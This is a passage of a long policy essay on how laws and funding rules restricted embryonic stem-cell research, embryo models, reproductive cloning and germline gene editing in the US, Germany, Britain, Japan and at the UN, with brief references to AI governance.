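As with stem cells, the limit applies only to federal funding. Steven Finkbeiner, a neuroscientist in San Francisco who used fetal tissue to study Alzheimer's disease, told The Washington Post that he hoped to continue if he could find money elsewhere.

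### Germany's imported cells

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to use an embryo for anything except its own survival, so no German scientist can legally take stem cells from one. But the Act does not mention stem cells already taken from embryos abroad. In 2000 Oliver Brüstle, a neuroscientist in Bonn, applied for a public grant to work on embryonic stem cells from Israel, and legislators realised that the law would not stop him.

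Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 bans the import and use of embryonic stem cells, except for lines that foreign laboratories made before 1 January 2002. Those lines must come from surplus embryos whose donors received no payment. A scientist who wants to use one needs a licence from the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, and must show that her research has an important aim that she cannot achieve with animal cells or other human cells. An ethics committee reviews each application.

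German lawmakers adopted a similar rule less than a year after Bush's speech, but theirs is much stricter. Bush's cut-off date limited only which research the government would fund, while Germany's applies to everyone, including private companies. A scientist who ignores the German date can go to prison for up to three years.

Critics thought it hypocritical to ban a practice at home and import its products. But one of the Act's stated aims is to ensure that German demand does not cause anyone to destroy embryos abroad, and the fixed cut-off date serves that aim.

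Within a few years the cut-off date had become inconvenient for German scientists. They had access to only a few lines, many of which carried traces of the animal cells on which laboratories had grown them. They could not use the newer lines that their foreign colleagues preferred, and some feared prosecution if they joined an international project that used them. In 2006 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, recommended abolishing the cut-off date.

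The Bundestag considered proposals to abolish the cut-off date, to keep it, and to end imports altogether. On 11 April 2008 it voted 346 to 228 for a compromise that moved the date to 1 May 2007. The new date was already eleven months in the past, so lines made in response to the vote would not qualify for import. Supporters of the compromise, including the research minister, Annette Schavan, a Catholic, presented it as a one-time change, and the date has apparently not moved since.

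Any cut-off date is hard to keep. Once foreign scientists have made new lines, refusing to use them saves no embryos and puts German patients at some disadvantage, so each parliament has a good reason to move the date once more. But a date that laboratories expect to move does not deter them from making new lines. The German parliament could make one exception in 2008 because German scientists were too small a share of the world market for many laboratories to have made lines in the hope of selling to them. Moving the date would have done more harm in a country that bought most of the world's cells.

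### Patents and the European Union's budget

In 1997 Brüstle applied for a German patent on nerve-cell precursors made from embryonic stem cells and a method for producing them. The environmental group Greenpeace challenged it, citing a European directive that forbids patents on the use of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes. Germany's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice to interpret the directive.

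In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the European court defined an embryo as any human egg from the moment of fertilisation. It held that nobody can patent an invention that requires the prior destruction of an embryo, even if the application never mentions embryos and the destruction took place long before. Rabb and Ginsburg had separated the cells from the embryo so that NIH could fund research on them, but the European court refused to make that separation when it faced much the same question about patents.

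The ruling did not forbid any research. A patent lets its owner stop others from copying an invention, so an owner who loses one can still use the invention but can no longer stop others from copying it. Many scientists still feared that companies would not invest in treatments they could not protect. The consequences were milder than they first seemed. In 2012 the German court let Brüstle keep a narrower patent, which excluded cells obtained by destroying embryos. Two years later the European court decided that an unfertilised egg stimulated to divide does not count as an embryo if it cannot develop into a human being.

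The European Union's research budget follows a rule much closer to the American one. It does not pay for making embryos for research, and the European Commission has promised not to fund projects that destroy embryos, including those that do so to obtain stem cells. The Union can still fund later research on the cells in countries whose laws allow it. Between 2012 and 2013, a citizens' campaign called One of Us collected over 1.7 million signatures to end this funding too. The Commission declined to propose a new law in 2014, and the Union's courts upheld its decision.

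| Rule | Making new stem-cell lines | Using existing lines |
|---|---|---|
| US federal money, 2001–2009 | Not funded | Funded for lines begun before 9 August 2001 |
| US federal money, since 2009 | Not funded | Funded for registered lines, with no additions since January 2026 |
| US private or state money | Legal in most states | Legal in most states |
| Germany, whoever pays | A crime | Legal with a licence, for lines made before 1 May 2007 |
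| European Union research budget | Not funded | Funded where national law permits |

### Did American research fall behind?

Bush's rule is the best studied of these limits. The simplest measure of its effect is the American share of the field's publications, which *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. The trend fits the complaint that the United States was losing its lead, but the field was tiny at first, so a few papers could change the share a lot. Other countries would also have been catching up with an American discovery even without the rule.

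Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to allow for this. They identified the articles that founded the field and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that was discovered at about the same time and that Bush's rule did not affect. If American research fell behind foreign research in stem cells after 2001 but not in RNA interference, the rule was the likely reason. They estimated that American output on embryonic stem cells was 35% to 40% lower than it would have been without the rule.

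Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. This makes sense, because a famous university could find a donor to pay for a second laboratory, and a foreign colleague could handle the cells that an American grant did not cover. A young scientist at an ordinary state university had neither option. The rule was meant to express a moral judgement, but it also shifted research towards scientists who were already well funded.

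Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States between 2001 and 2010*. They found that American work on embryonic stem cells lagged briefly in the early 2000s, then kept pace with other stem-cell and genetic research, and they detected no significant effect on the total over the whole period. They also found that the research became concentrated in a few states and increased in countries with looser rules.

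The increase abroad suggests that a comparison with foreign scientists may exaggerate the American loss. Suppose Americans and foreigners would each have published 100 papers without the rule, but with it the Americans published 80 and the foreigners 110. American output would have fallen by 20%, but by 27% relative to foreign output. The estimate of 35% to 40% may therefore somewhat overstate what American laboratories lost, and it certainly overstates what the world lost.

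Some scientists left the country. A few weeks before Bush's speech, when nobody knew what the president would decide, Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he was moving to Cambridge, England. But there was no mass emigration, because it was easier to move to another state or send the work to a collaborator.

Bush's limit on federal funding moved money more than it moved researchers. Karmali, Jones and Levine (2010), in *Tracking and Assessing the Rise of State-Funded Stem Cell Research*, counted nearly 750 grants worth about $1.25 billion from six states by the end of 2009. Not all of this replaced missing federal money, because the states also paid for research that NIH would have funded. Still, the limit prompted several states to spend public money on the research it restricted, an outcome its supporters did not want.

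Uncertainty probably did as much damage as the funding limit itself. A laboratory can plan around a rule it expects to last, by using an old cell line or finding another funder, but not around a judge stopping its grant and a higher court restoring the money 17 days later. American rules on embryonic stem cells have depended on who is president, whereas Britain's 14-day limit has survived every change of government since 1990. A scientist choosing a field for the next ten years might reasonably prefer Britain, even though its rules are stricter.

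### What a funding limit can achieve

Whether Bush's rule succeeded depends on its purpose. Some opponents of embryo research mainly wanted to keep the government from taking part in destroying embryos or encouraging others to do so. For them the rule largely worked, because for eight years federal funding gave no one a reason to make a new line. On this view, continued research elsewhere does not count against the rule, just as a pacifist who refuses to pay for a war has not failed if the war goes on.

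If the rule was meant to protect embryos, it achieved little. By the end of the decade, laboratories around the world had made more than 1,000 embryonic stem-cell lines, many of them in the United States. The limit probably prevented some American laboratories from making more, but nobody has produced a good estimate of how many embryos that spared, and clinics would have discarded many of them anyway.

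A limit on government funding can nearly stop research when no one else is likely to pay for it. Early work with no product in sight is the most vulnerable, which may be why the American shortfall was largest in the first two years. The limit becomes ineffective as soon as someone else expects the research to bring them money, prestige or cures.

A government that stops funding research also gives up much of its influence over it. NIH can insist on informed consent and forbid payments to embryo donors only because scientists want its grants. A company that doesn't apply for grants can ignore these conditions unless a state law imposes them. In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, tried to fill the gap with guidelines that included a 14-day limit on growing embryos. Most universities followed them, but no federal inspector could enforce them. Britain allowed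 more of the research, but a scientist there could be imprisoned for keeping an embryo past 14 days.

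## Substitutes for embryos, and embryo models the law did not foresee

The legislators in Washington, Berlin and London assumed that human pluripotent cells could come only from embryos. That stopped being true in 2007, when two teams made such cells from adult skin. Many opponents of embryonic stem-cell research welcomed the new cells, and the dispute became much less heated. But scientists have since learned to grow pluripotent cells into structures that resemble embryos, and many embryo laws do not clearly cover these structures.

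### The search for another source

In May 2005, while Congress was arguing over President Bush's cut-off date, the President's Council on Bioethics published a white paper on ways to get pluripotent cells without killing an embryo. One was to take living cells from IVF embryos that had stopped dividing, much as surgeons take organs from people who have died. The Council thought this acceptable if scientists could reliably tell when an embryo was dead. Another was to remove a single cell from a living embryo, as clinics already do for genetic tests, and grow a stem-cell line from it. The Council objected to putting an embryo at risk for research that would not benefit it.

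William Hurlbut, a member of the Council, proposed switching off a gene that normal development requires before carrying out nuclear transfer, so that the product would yield stem cells but never organise itself into an embryo. Critics replied that he would be making a disabled embryo and calling it something else.

The last proposal was to turn adult cells back into pluripotent ones. The Council saw no moral objection, provided that the cells did not revert so far that they became embryos, but no one yet knew how to make adult cells pluripotent.

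### Reprogramming with four genes

Fifteen months later, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University reported that they had done it in mice. Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, and its type depends on which of them are active. The two scientists picked 24 genes that seemed to matter in mouse embryonic stem cells and used viruses to carry all of them into mouse skin cells. A few of the cells became pluripotent. Yamanaka and Takahashi then left out one gene at a time and found that four were enough: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc.

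In November 2007 Yamanaka's team got the same result in human skin cells with the same four genes. James Thomson's team, which had grown the first human embryonic stem cells, announced its own version on the same day, using two of those genes and two others.

These first induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells were too dangerous for patients. The gene c-Myc can cause cancer, the viruses left the genes they carried permanently in the cells' DNA, and about a fifth of the mice that Yamanaka's team bred from iPS cells developed tumours. Laboratories have since learned to reprogramme cells with genes that disappear afterwards.

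iPS cells eased the dispute without changing anyone's mind about embryos, because scientists could make them without destroying one. The new cells also gave scientists less reason to clone human embryos, since they carry a patient's own genes and require no eggs. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, said in November 2007 that he would drop his plans to clone human embryos and work on reprogramming.

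### Did restriction produce the substitute?

Supporters of Bush's funding limit quickly claimed credit. Charles Krauthammer, who had served on the Council, wrote that the discovery had vindicated the president. If he was right, this history should encourage anyone who wants to restrict a technology, because it suggests that restrictions can push scientists towards something better.

There is some evidence for this. Yamanaka told The New York Times in 2007 that he had looked at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's clinic, thought there was little difference between it and his daughters, and decided there must be another way. FASEB's remark that federal limits pushed scientists towards iPS cells is weaker evidence, since it describes what they did after iPS cells were discovered.

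But Yamanaka was following his conscience, and American funding rules did not bind him. His 2006 experiment used mouse cells, so laws on human embryos did not restrict it. Scientists also wanted tissue that matched the patient, which gave them a medical reason to try reprogramming regardless of the law. They had reason to think it was possible, because John Gurdon had grown tadpoles from the nuclei of frog gut cells in 1962.

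The discovery also drew heavily on embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka chose his 24 genes for their role in mouse embryonic cells. For the human version, both teams relied on methods developed for growing human embryonic cells, and they checked their results against those cells. Thomson rejected the claim of vindication, and wrote with Alan Leshner in The Washington Post that both teams had depended entirely on earlier embryonic stem-cell research.

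A worldwide ban in 1998 on taking cells from human embryos would not have prevented the mouse experiment, but it would probably have delayed the human one. The looser limits that governments chose left scientists free to study animal cells and at least some human lines. This made a substitute more valuable without cutting off the knowledge needed to find it. The limits may have led to iPS cells slightly sooner, but nobody has shown that they did. One success is also a poor guide to how often restriction produces a substitute, because people seldom write about the cases where no substitute was found.

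### The two kinds of cell as medicine

Embryonic cells reached patients first, but progress was slow. *The Future of Regenerative Medicine* reports that the American company Geron filed a 22,000-page application for a trial in people with spinal cord injuries. Regulators approved the trial in 2009, but Geron stopped it for financial reasons after treating half of the planned patients. A successor company treated 25 people and in 2019 reported signs of better movement and no safety concerns after a year.

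Since 2018, new trials of iPS cells have outnumbered those of embryonic cells. A June 2024 search of trial registries, reported in *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies*, found 164 studies that mentioned iPS cells and 73 that mentioned embryonic stem cells. This count is crude, because some of the studies may only make cells from patients' blood and never transplant any. *Gene and Cell Therapy in Regenerative Medicine* cites a stricter count of 115 approved trials that had treated more than 1,200 patients with iPS or embryonic cells by December 2024. No safety problem common to the products had emerged.

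The most striking results so far come from embryonic cells. Zimislecel, a treatment for type 1 diabetes, grew out of work in Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard. Doctors infuse insulin-producing cells into patients whose blood sugar sometimes falls dangerously low. Vertex (2025), the company developing it, followed 12 people for a year after a full dose. Ten no longer needed to take insulin, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar from day 90 onward. Two people in the trial died, and the company considers their deaths unrelated to the treatment.

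The patients have to take drugs that suppress the immune system, so the treatment makes sense only for people whose diabetes is already very dangerous. Vertex had hoped to avoid the drugs by enclosing the cells in a protective device, but patients given that version did not produce enough insulin to benefit, and the company abandoned it.

Doctors have tried both kinds of cell in people with Parkinson's disease, to replace the brain cells that make dopamine. BlueRock, a subsidiary of Bayer, gave a product made from embryonic cells to 12 patients and in 2025 began a larger trial that compares it with sham surgery. Treatments made from iPS cells have gone further in Japan, where the government gave conditional approval on 6 March 2026 to Amchepry, for Parkinson's, and ReHeart, sheets of heart muscle for people with heart disease. Teletica's *Japón aprueba tratamiento para la enfermedad de Parkinson*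 (2026) reports that seven patients took part in the Amchepry trial, each receiving five or ten million cells. Four of the six whose symptoms doctors assessed had improved after two years, according to Destination Santé's *Maladie de Parkinson* (2026). News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* reports that the first patient to receive the approved product, a woman in her fifties, had her operation in early October and has returned to work.

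Improvement in four of six patients is weak evidence, because the trial had no comparison group and people with Parkinson's often feel better after any operation they believe in. The companies have seven years to collect better data. Some experts also fear that leftover stem cells could form tumours, but no tumours appeared in the trial.

Amchepry's cells come from a donor, not the patient, as El Español's *Japón cambia de estrategia* (2026) explains. Making a separate cell line for each patient would be slow and expensive. So iPS treatments have mostly not yet provided the matched tissue that scientists hoped for, and their main advantage over embryonic cells is still moral.

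Vertex estimates that a first approval of zimislecel could serve about 60,000 people. A full ban on embryonic stem cells would probably have delayed their treatment without preventing it. In 2024 a Chinese team reported that a woman with type 1 diabetes had stopped needing insulin after a transplant of cells made from her own reprogrammed tissue. But she was one patient, and under a ban human iPS cells might have arrived years later. If the larger trials confirm zimislecel's early results, a ban would therefore probably have meant some years of dangerous illness for tens of thousands of people. An opponent would point to the embryos destroyed, but these are very few, since a single cell line can supply every patient. People who think an embryo has only modest value will find the choice easy, while those who think it is a person will not weigh embryos against patients' health at all.

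### Structures that imitate embryos

iPS cells could replace embryos as a source of tissue, but they could not by themselves show how an embryo develops. For that, scientists have turned to stem-cell-based embryo models, which they can grow from either kind of pluripotent cell. To make a blastoid, which imitates a blastocyst, a researcher puts a few dozen cells in a tiny well with chemicals that steer them towards the blastocyst's three cell types. The cells clump together, sort themselves and form a hollow ball within days. Gastruloids imitate a later stage, when the body plan appears. They grow a head-to-tail axis and sometimes a rudimentary heart, but they lack the tissues that would form the placenta.

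Laboratories can produce these models, unlike embryos, in large numbers and use them to study miscarriage or test whether a drug would harm a fetus. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026) describes how closely the models resemble embryos. Human blastoids contain all three cell types, though too few of one. The most complete human models occasionally reach about the stage of a 14-day embryo, but their shapes vary. Mouse models have developed further, forming beating hearts and the beginnings of a brain, though with structural defects. No mouse or monkey blastoid has successfully implanted in a womb.

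Scientists cannot easily tell how much these differences matter. To judge whether a model resembles a three-week embryo, they need a real one for comparison, which the 14-day rule forbids them to grow. *The ethics of human-embryoids model* calls this a vicious circle, because the models were meant to spare embryos. The decisive test would be to place a model in a woman's womb, which nearly everyone regards as indefensible.

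Some teams aim to build a model indistinguishable from an embryo, according to *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*. If they succeed, the old dispute would return. Opponents such as Robert George think an embryo matters because it is a whole human organism, so it would make no difference to them that a scientist had started with skin cells. The case for treating a model differently from an embryo weakens as the model becomes more useful for learning about embryos.

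### Laws about fertilised eggs

Many laws define an embryo by how it began. In *What counts as an embryo?*, Sawai, Ishida and colleagues (2026) compared six Asian jurisdictions and found that South Korea and Taiwan tie the definition to a fertilised egg. An embryo model has no fertilised egg, so their embryo laws do not apply to it, however closely it resembles an embryo. China and Malaysia have no statutory definition, although China issued guidelines on embryo models in 2025. Singapore's definition includes embryos that began to develop by means other than fertilisation, but no court has decided whether that covers embryo models.

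Britain met the same problem with cloning. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", because its drafters knew of no other kind. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, an anti-abortion group argued that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos, since cloning does not involve fertilisation. The High Court agreed in November 2001. British law then had no clear ban on trying to clone a child, so Parliament passed an emergency one within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, holding that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos however scientists made them.

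Judges were able to extend the Act to cloned embryos because they were so similar to fertilised ones. Today's embryo models are not similar enough, but later ones might be. In an account published by Progress Educational Trust, the chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' working group on models explains how a model could come to count as an embryo in British law. The fertility regulator could adopt a broader definition, a court could decide that a model is an embryo in the ordinary meaning of the word, or ministers could change the definition by regulation. She fears the change could come too late to stop unethical research, or so early that it would block useful work.

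Other countries define an embryo by what it could become. Japan's cloning law covers cells capable of developing into an individual in the womb. Australia's law also isn't limited to fertilised eggs, so Australian scientists may not grow blastoids past 14 days. The US Congress went further still in the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which includes any organism derived from human cells by cloning or "any other means", so it covers a model only if the model is an organism. These definitions are harder to get around, but officials must judge a capacity that nobody is allowed to test directly.

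### What could replace a limit in days

Counting days is a poor way to judge how far an embryo model has developed. Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models*, point out that a model can skip stages, develop at an unpredictable speed, or contain only some of the tissues an embryo would have at a given age. A model on its fifth day in the dish may resemble a two-week-old embryo.

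The ISSCR, the stem-cell scientists' society, first tried to sort models by type. In 2021 it required full review only for "integrated" models, which include the tissues that support an embryo as well as those that form its body. Scientists soon found that models without all the supporting tissues could also develop in complex ways. In *Stem cell-based embryo models*, a report by the society's own working group, Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) concluded that the distinction was no longer useful.

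| Rules or proposal | Review | How long a model may grow | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSCR guidelines, 2025 | A specialist committee reviews every organised three-dimensional model | To an end point fixed for each project | None |
| Japanese guidelines, April 2026 | An ethics committee reviews every project, and the ministry receives notice | For the shortest time the research needs | Government guidelines |
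| UK code of practice, 2024 | An oversight committee considers each project | To a limit the committee sets | None |
| Nuffield Council proposals, 2024 | As in the UK code at first, with legislation to follow | Never past the equivalent of a 56-day embryo | Would require a new Act in part |
| Moris and colleagues, 2026 | A committee weighs several features together | To an end point the researchers propose and the committee accepts | None |

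The first four all rule out placing a human embryo model in a womb, and the Nuffield Council wants Parliament to make this a crime. The ISSCR also forbids growing a model to viability in an artificial womb. Its guidelines, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), add that an open-ended time limit is "never appropriate".

A team could still avoid review for a while by dividing its work. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, imagine a laboratory that develops placental tissue under one protocol and a womb lining under another, neither of which counts as an embryo model. Lewis and Holm want scientists to consult the committee as soon as they plan to combine such parts into something more like an embryo.

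Japan's rules are the most relaxed about how long embryo models may be grown. Kamisato and Akutsu, who helped to develop the rules, report in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (2026) that a government working group favoured an upper limit. The expert panel above it dropped the idea because models with a human form or a working brain seemed implausible for now. That is a poor reason, because the 14-day rule was easy to agree on largely when no laboratory could reach the limit. A country that waits until scientists can grow such models will have to persuade them to give up work they can already do. The panel's caution about choosing a number too early is more understandable, and officials should at least learn when the science changes through the requirement to notify the ministry. The panel also called its report an interim summary, so researchers have fair warning that stricter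 rules may follow.

Moris and colleagues go furthest in explaining what a limit should protect. They want committees to consider how advanced a model is, how many organ systems it combines, whether it could reach the fetal stage, and whether it could form working nerve circuits, which might allow it to feel pain. Many scientists think a fetus cannot feel pain before 22 to 24 weeks, but others put the earliest possibility at 12 weeks, and nobody knows how little nervous tissue would be enough. Moris and colleagues therefore want experiments to stop well before pain might be possible. They also want committees to consider features that disturb the public, such as a face or fingers, even if those features have no moral importance in themselves.

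A scientist might try to satisfy such a committee by building in a genetic "kill switch" or growing the model in anaesthetic. Moris and colleagues warn that this raises a new question about the status of something whose abilities a scientist has suppressed. Hurlbut's critics had asked a similar question about his altered embryos twenty years earlier.

These features match what people care about much better than a number of days does, but they lack the clarity that made the 14-day rule work. Two committees could weigh them in good faith and reach opposite answers, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a laboratory had broken its promise. A fixed outer limit would help. Embryologists divide the first eight weeks of development into standard stages by visible anatomy, so a rule could forbid growing any model past a chosen stage. France already stops the more complete models at the equivalent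 of 28 days. Committees could then judge features within the limit, though they would still have to decide what to do about a model with an advanced brain and little else.

### Substitutes, loopholes and the wording of rules

iPS cells dissolved a conflict because the two sides wanted different things. Scientists wanted pluripotent cells and did not much care where they came from, while opponents objected to the source and had no quarrel with the cells. Where people object to the product itself, as most do to a cloned child, a new way of making it settles nothing. A substitute also has to do the job, and scientists opposed NIH's 2026 pause on new lines partly because iPS cells do not yet do all of it. People who propose narrower AI as a substitute for superintelligence will have to show that it provides most of what developers and the public want.

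Embryo models create the opposite difficulty, because research can move outside a rule without anyone breaking it. Definitions based on a method are precise but go out of date when someone invents another method, while those based on capacity last longer but leave more room for dispute. A legislature can reduce the problem by stating what its rule is meant to protect, which guides judges when the wording does not settle a case, and by requiring a review every few years. It can also require scientists to report new methods before using them, as Japan now does for embryo models, so that officials learn of gaps before anyone exploits them.

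## Outright bans: reproductive cloning and inherited gene editing

Legislators are more likely to ban a technology outright when people object to what it produces. Nearly every government opposes the birth of cloned children, and no country has authorised doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. But these bans are mostly national laws with gaps between them, because states failed to agree on a cloning treaty.

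### Drawing the line at the womb

Many countries let scientists clone embryos for research but forbid anyone to place them in a womb. The research might help patients, and people who accept research on other embryos have little reason to treat cloned ones differently. A cloned pregnancy would endanger a woman and a child for a benefit that few people need. The ban also sets a clear limit, since nobody transfers an embryo by accident.

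UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997), published the year the world learned about Dolly the sheep, calls reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity and says states should not permit it. It does not mention cloning for research, and it only asks UNESCO's bioethics committee to consider whether inherited genetic changes "could be contrary to human dignity". The declaration is not binding. A 1998 European protocol binds the states that ratify it, but only 23 of the Council of Europe's 47 members had done so when Langlois (2017) reviewed these rules in *The global governance of human cloning*.

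Britain banned reproductive cloning in an emergency law that followed the High Court's ruling on cloned embryos. The Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* show that the House of Commons took the bill through every stage in a single day, 29 November. The Act's only offence is placing in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The Act left scientists free to clone embryos for their stem cells, which the government had made lawful earlier that year.

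The 2001 Act's wording was broader than most. Langlois notes that national bans usually refer to nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly, so they do not cover newer techniques. But edited embryos normally begin with fertilisation, so the Act did not cover them. In 2008 Parliament replaced the Act with a rule that covers both cloned and edited embryos. Doctors may transfer only a "permitted embryo", which must come from an egg and a sperm and have unaltered DNA. The rule allows an exception for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, and in 2015 Parliament approved one that uses donated mitochondria. Doctors in Newcastle announced eight births from this treatment in 2025. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children, so Britain already permits one kind of inherited genetic change.

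The New Atlantis objects to laws that let scientists create cloned embryos but forbid anyone to carry one to birth, because such laws in effect require the embryos' destruction. Someone who thinks an embryo is a human being with a right to life could regard such a law as worse than no law at all. A similar objection helped to prevent an international treaty.

### How the United Nations lost a treaty

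In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to prepare a treaty against human reproductive cloning. According to Langlois, some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of cloning for research, so they insisted on banning both. States that wanted to allow the research could not accept a ban on both. After four years the Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a declaration instead.

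The UN General Assembly adopted its non-binding declaration on human cloning in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The Assembly asked states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. If "inasmuch as" means "because", the Assembly condemned all human cloning. If it means "to the extent that", each state can decide which kinds to condemn. South Africa's representative thought the ambiguity was deliberate.

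The United Nations record of the debate shows that delegates agreed in opposing reproductive cloning but disagreed over the declaration. Germany voted for it and France voted against it, although they had proposed the treaty together. Norway bans both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus. China and India also voted against it, while repeating that they opposed reproductive cloning. Singapore's representative complained that the original initiative "was hijacked", and Costa Rica's blamed a small group of states for rejecting any reference to human life.

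Supporters of a total ban were using the general wish to prevent cloned births to win a ban on research cloning as well, which many states did not want. This was a reasonable gamble for people who believed that research cloning kills human beings, but it failed. Research continued in the countries that allowed it, and there was no binding worldwide ban on cloned births. A treaty that banned cloned births and was expressly neutral on research might have passed. The United Nations University (2007) later judged that a ban on cloned births that left each nation free to permit controlled research had the best political prospects.

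UNESCO tried to revive the idea of a treaty. Its expert working group recommended one in 2008, dropped the recommendation in 2009 and restored it in 2010, but many governments were unwilling to reopen the argument. In 2011 the departing chair of its bioethics committee said that consensus would always be impossible because the underlying disagreement was about the status of the early embryo. By then iPS cells had removed much of the scientific reason for cloning embryos, so states could compromise without giving up much research. UNESCO's experts and its member governments had both come to support a ban by 2015, but by 2017 nobody had begun to draft one.

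The lost treaty might not have achieved much, since it would have bound only the states that ratified it, and many states with advanced laboratories already had their own bans. Its main value would have been in states without one. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning*, 140 UN members still had no law against reproductive cloning in 2007.

### Why nobody has cloned a child

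In December 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test the claim. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child in the 30 years since Dolly's birth. A child could have been cloned in secret, though a parent or doctor would have had to keep quiet for years.

Laws cannot be the whole explanation, because many countries had none. The United States still has no federal statute against cloning a child, although the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt.

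Demand is harder to judge. Inter Press Service reports that a co-author of the United Nations University's study thought tens of millions of infertile couples might welcome cloning, but that is probably far too high, because most of them could use IVF or a donor's eggs or sperm. Cloning would appeal mainly to people who cannot produce eggs or sperm and insist on a genetic link, or to people who want to replace someone who has died. Still, some demand exists. Owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, and two fertility doctors claimed in 2001 that hundreds of couples had volunteered for human cloning.

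Reproductive cloning is technically very difficult. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. At that rate, human cloning would require about ten women for each child. The scientists had made those embryos from fetal cells. When they used cells from adult monkeys, as cloning an adult human would require, they transferred embryos to 42 surrogates, and both of the babies born soon died.

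Some doctors may have tried to clone a child and failed because it is difficult, or doctors who might have succeeded may have decided against it because it is dangerous. The same failures are evidence for both explanations, but the following observations would help to distinguish them.

| Main reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Law | Attempts in countries without a ban, and fewer attempts after a country passes one |
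| Danger | Capable teams refuse now, but begin once cloned monkeys are reliably healthy |
| Low demand | Few requests to clinics even where cloning is both legal and safe |
| Technical difficulty | Records or former staff eventually reveal failed attempts |

Gene editing is a partial comparison. Scientists disapproved of edited babies too, but editing an embryo adds only one step to ordinary IVF, and the first edited babies were born about six years after the main technique was invented. This suggests that difficulty and danger have done more than law or disapproval to prevent cloned births. If so, the bans on cloning are largely untested, as the 14-day limit was before 2016.

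### Scientists ask each other to wait

The technique was CRISPR-Cas9, in which a guide molecule finds a chosen stretch of DNA and an enzyme cuts it. Doctors already use it to treat sickle cell disease by altering patients' blood-forming cells, and the patients' children do not inherit the change. Germline editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, and its effects can pass to every later generation.

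In March 2015, amid rumours that someone had edited human embryos, a group including Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR, urged scientists not to use it to make babies. Another group, led by Edward Lanphier, asked scientists to stop editing human embryos even for research. In April, a Chinese team published the first such experiment, which used embryos that could not have developed to birth.

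That December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate, but they wanted laboratory research to continue. This conditional prohibition had no legal force. The Future of Life Institute would later propose much the same two conditions for superintelligence.

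Some countries did have binding rules. About 30 European states have ratified a 1997 convention that forbids deliberate changes to the genes of descendants. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Like the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, this ban lapses unless Congress renews it each year. The Guardian (2026) counts only 70 countries with laws against germline editing, though it describes a "worldwide legal prohibition". The other countries have never authorised the practice.

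### He Jiankui's edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He edited their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and had some transferred to the women. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Designing babies*, *MIT Technology Review* broke the story in November 2018, just before a second international summit. One of the women had given birth to twin girls, and a third child was later born to another woman.

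Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. It exposed the children to the risk of unintended changes to their DNA for very little benefit, since clinics can wash sperm to avoid passing on HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally because China had guidelines against what he did but no law specifically making it a crime. China's parliament added one in an amendment that took effect in 2021.

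The scientists' request to wait had not stopped He Jiankui. Some foreign scientists had known or suspected his plans, and none of them alerted the public. William Hurlbut, who had proposed altered embryos as a source of stem cells, had discussed the ethics with him at length and tried to discourage him. But many laboratories could have done the same thing by 2018, and there has been no confirmed case since. He Jiankui's punishment probably helped deter others, as did the notoriety he gained instead of the admiration he had expected.

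### Two calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. They suggested that no country allow the practice for about five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad support among its own people. Governments did not adopt the plan. The safety problems were still unsolved in 2024, when the five years would have ended.

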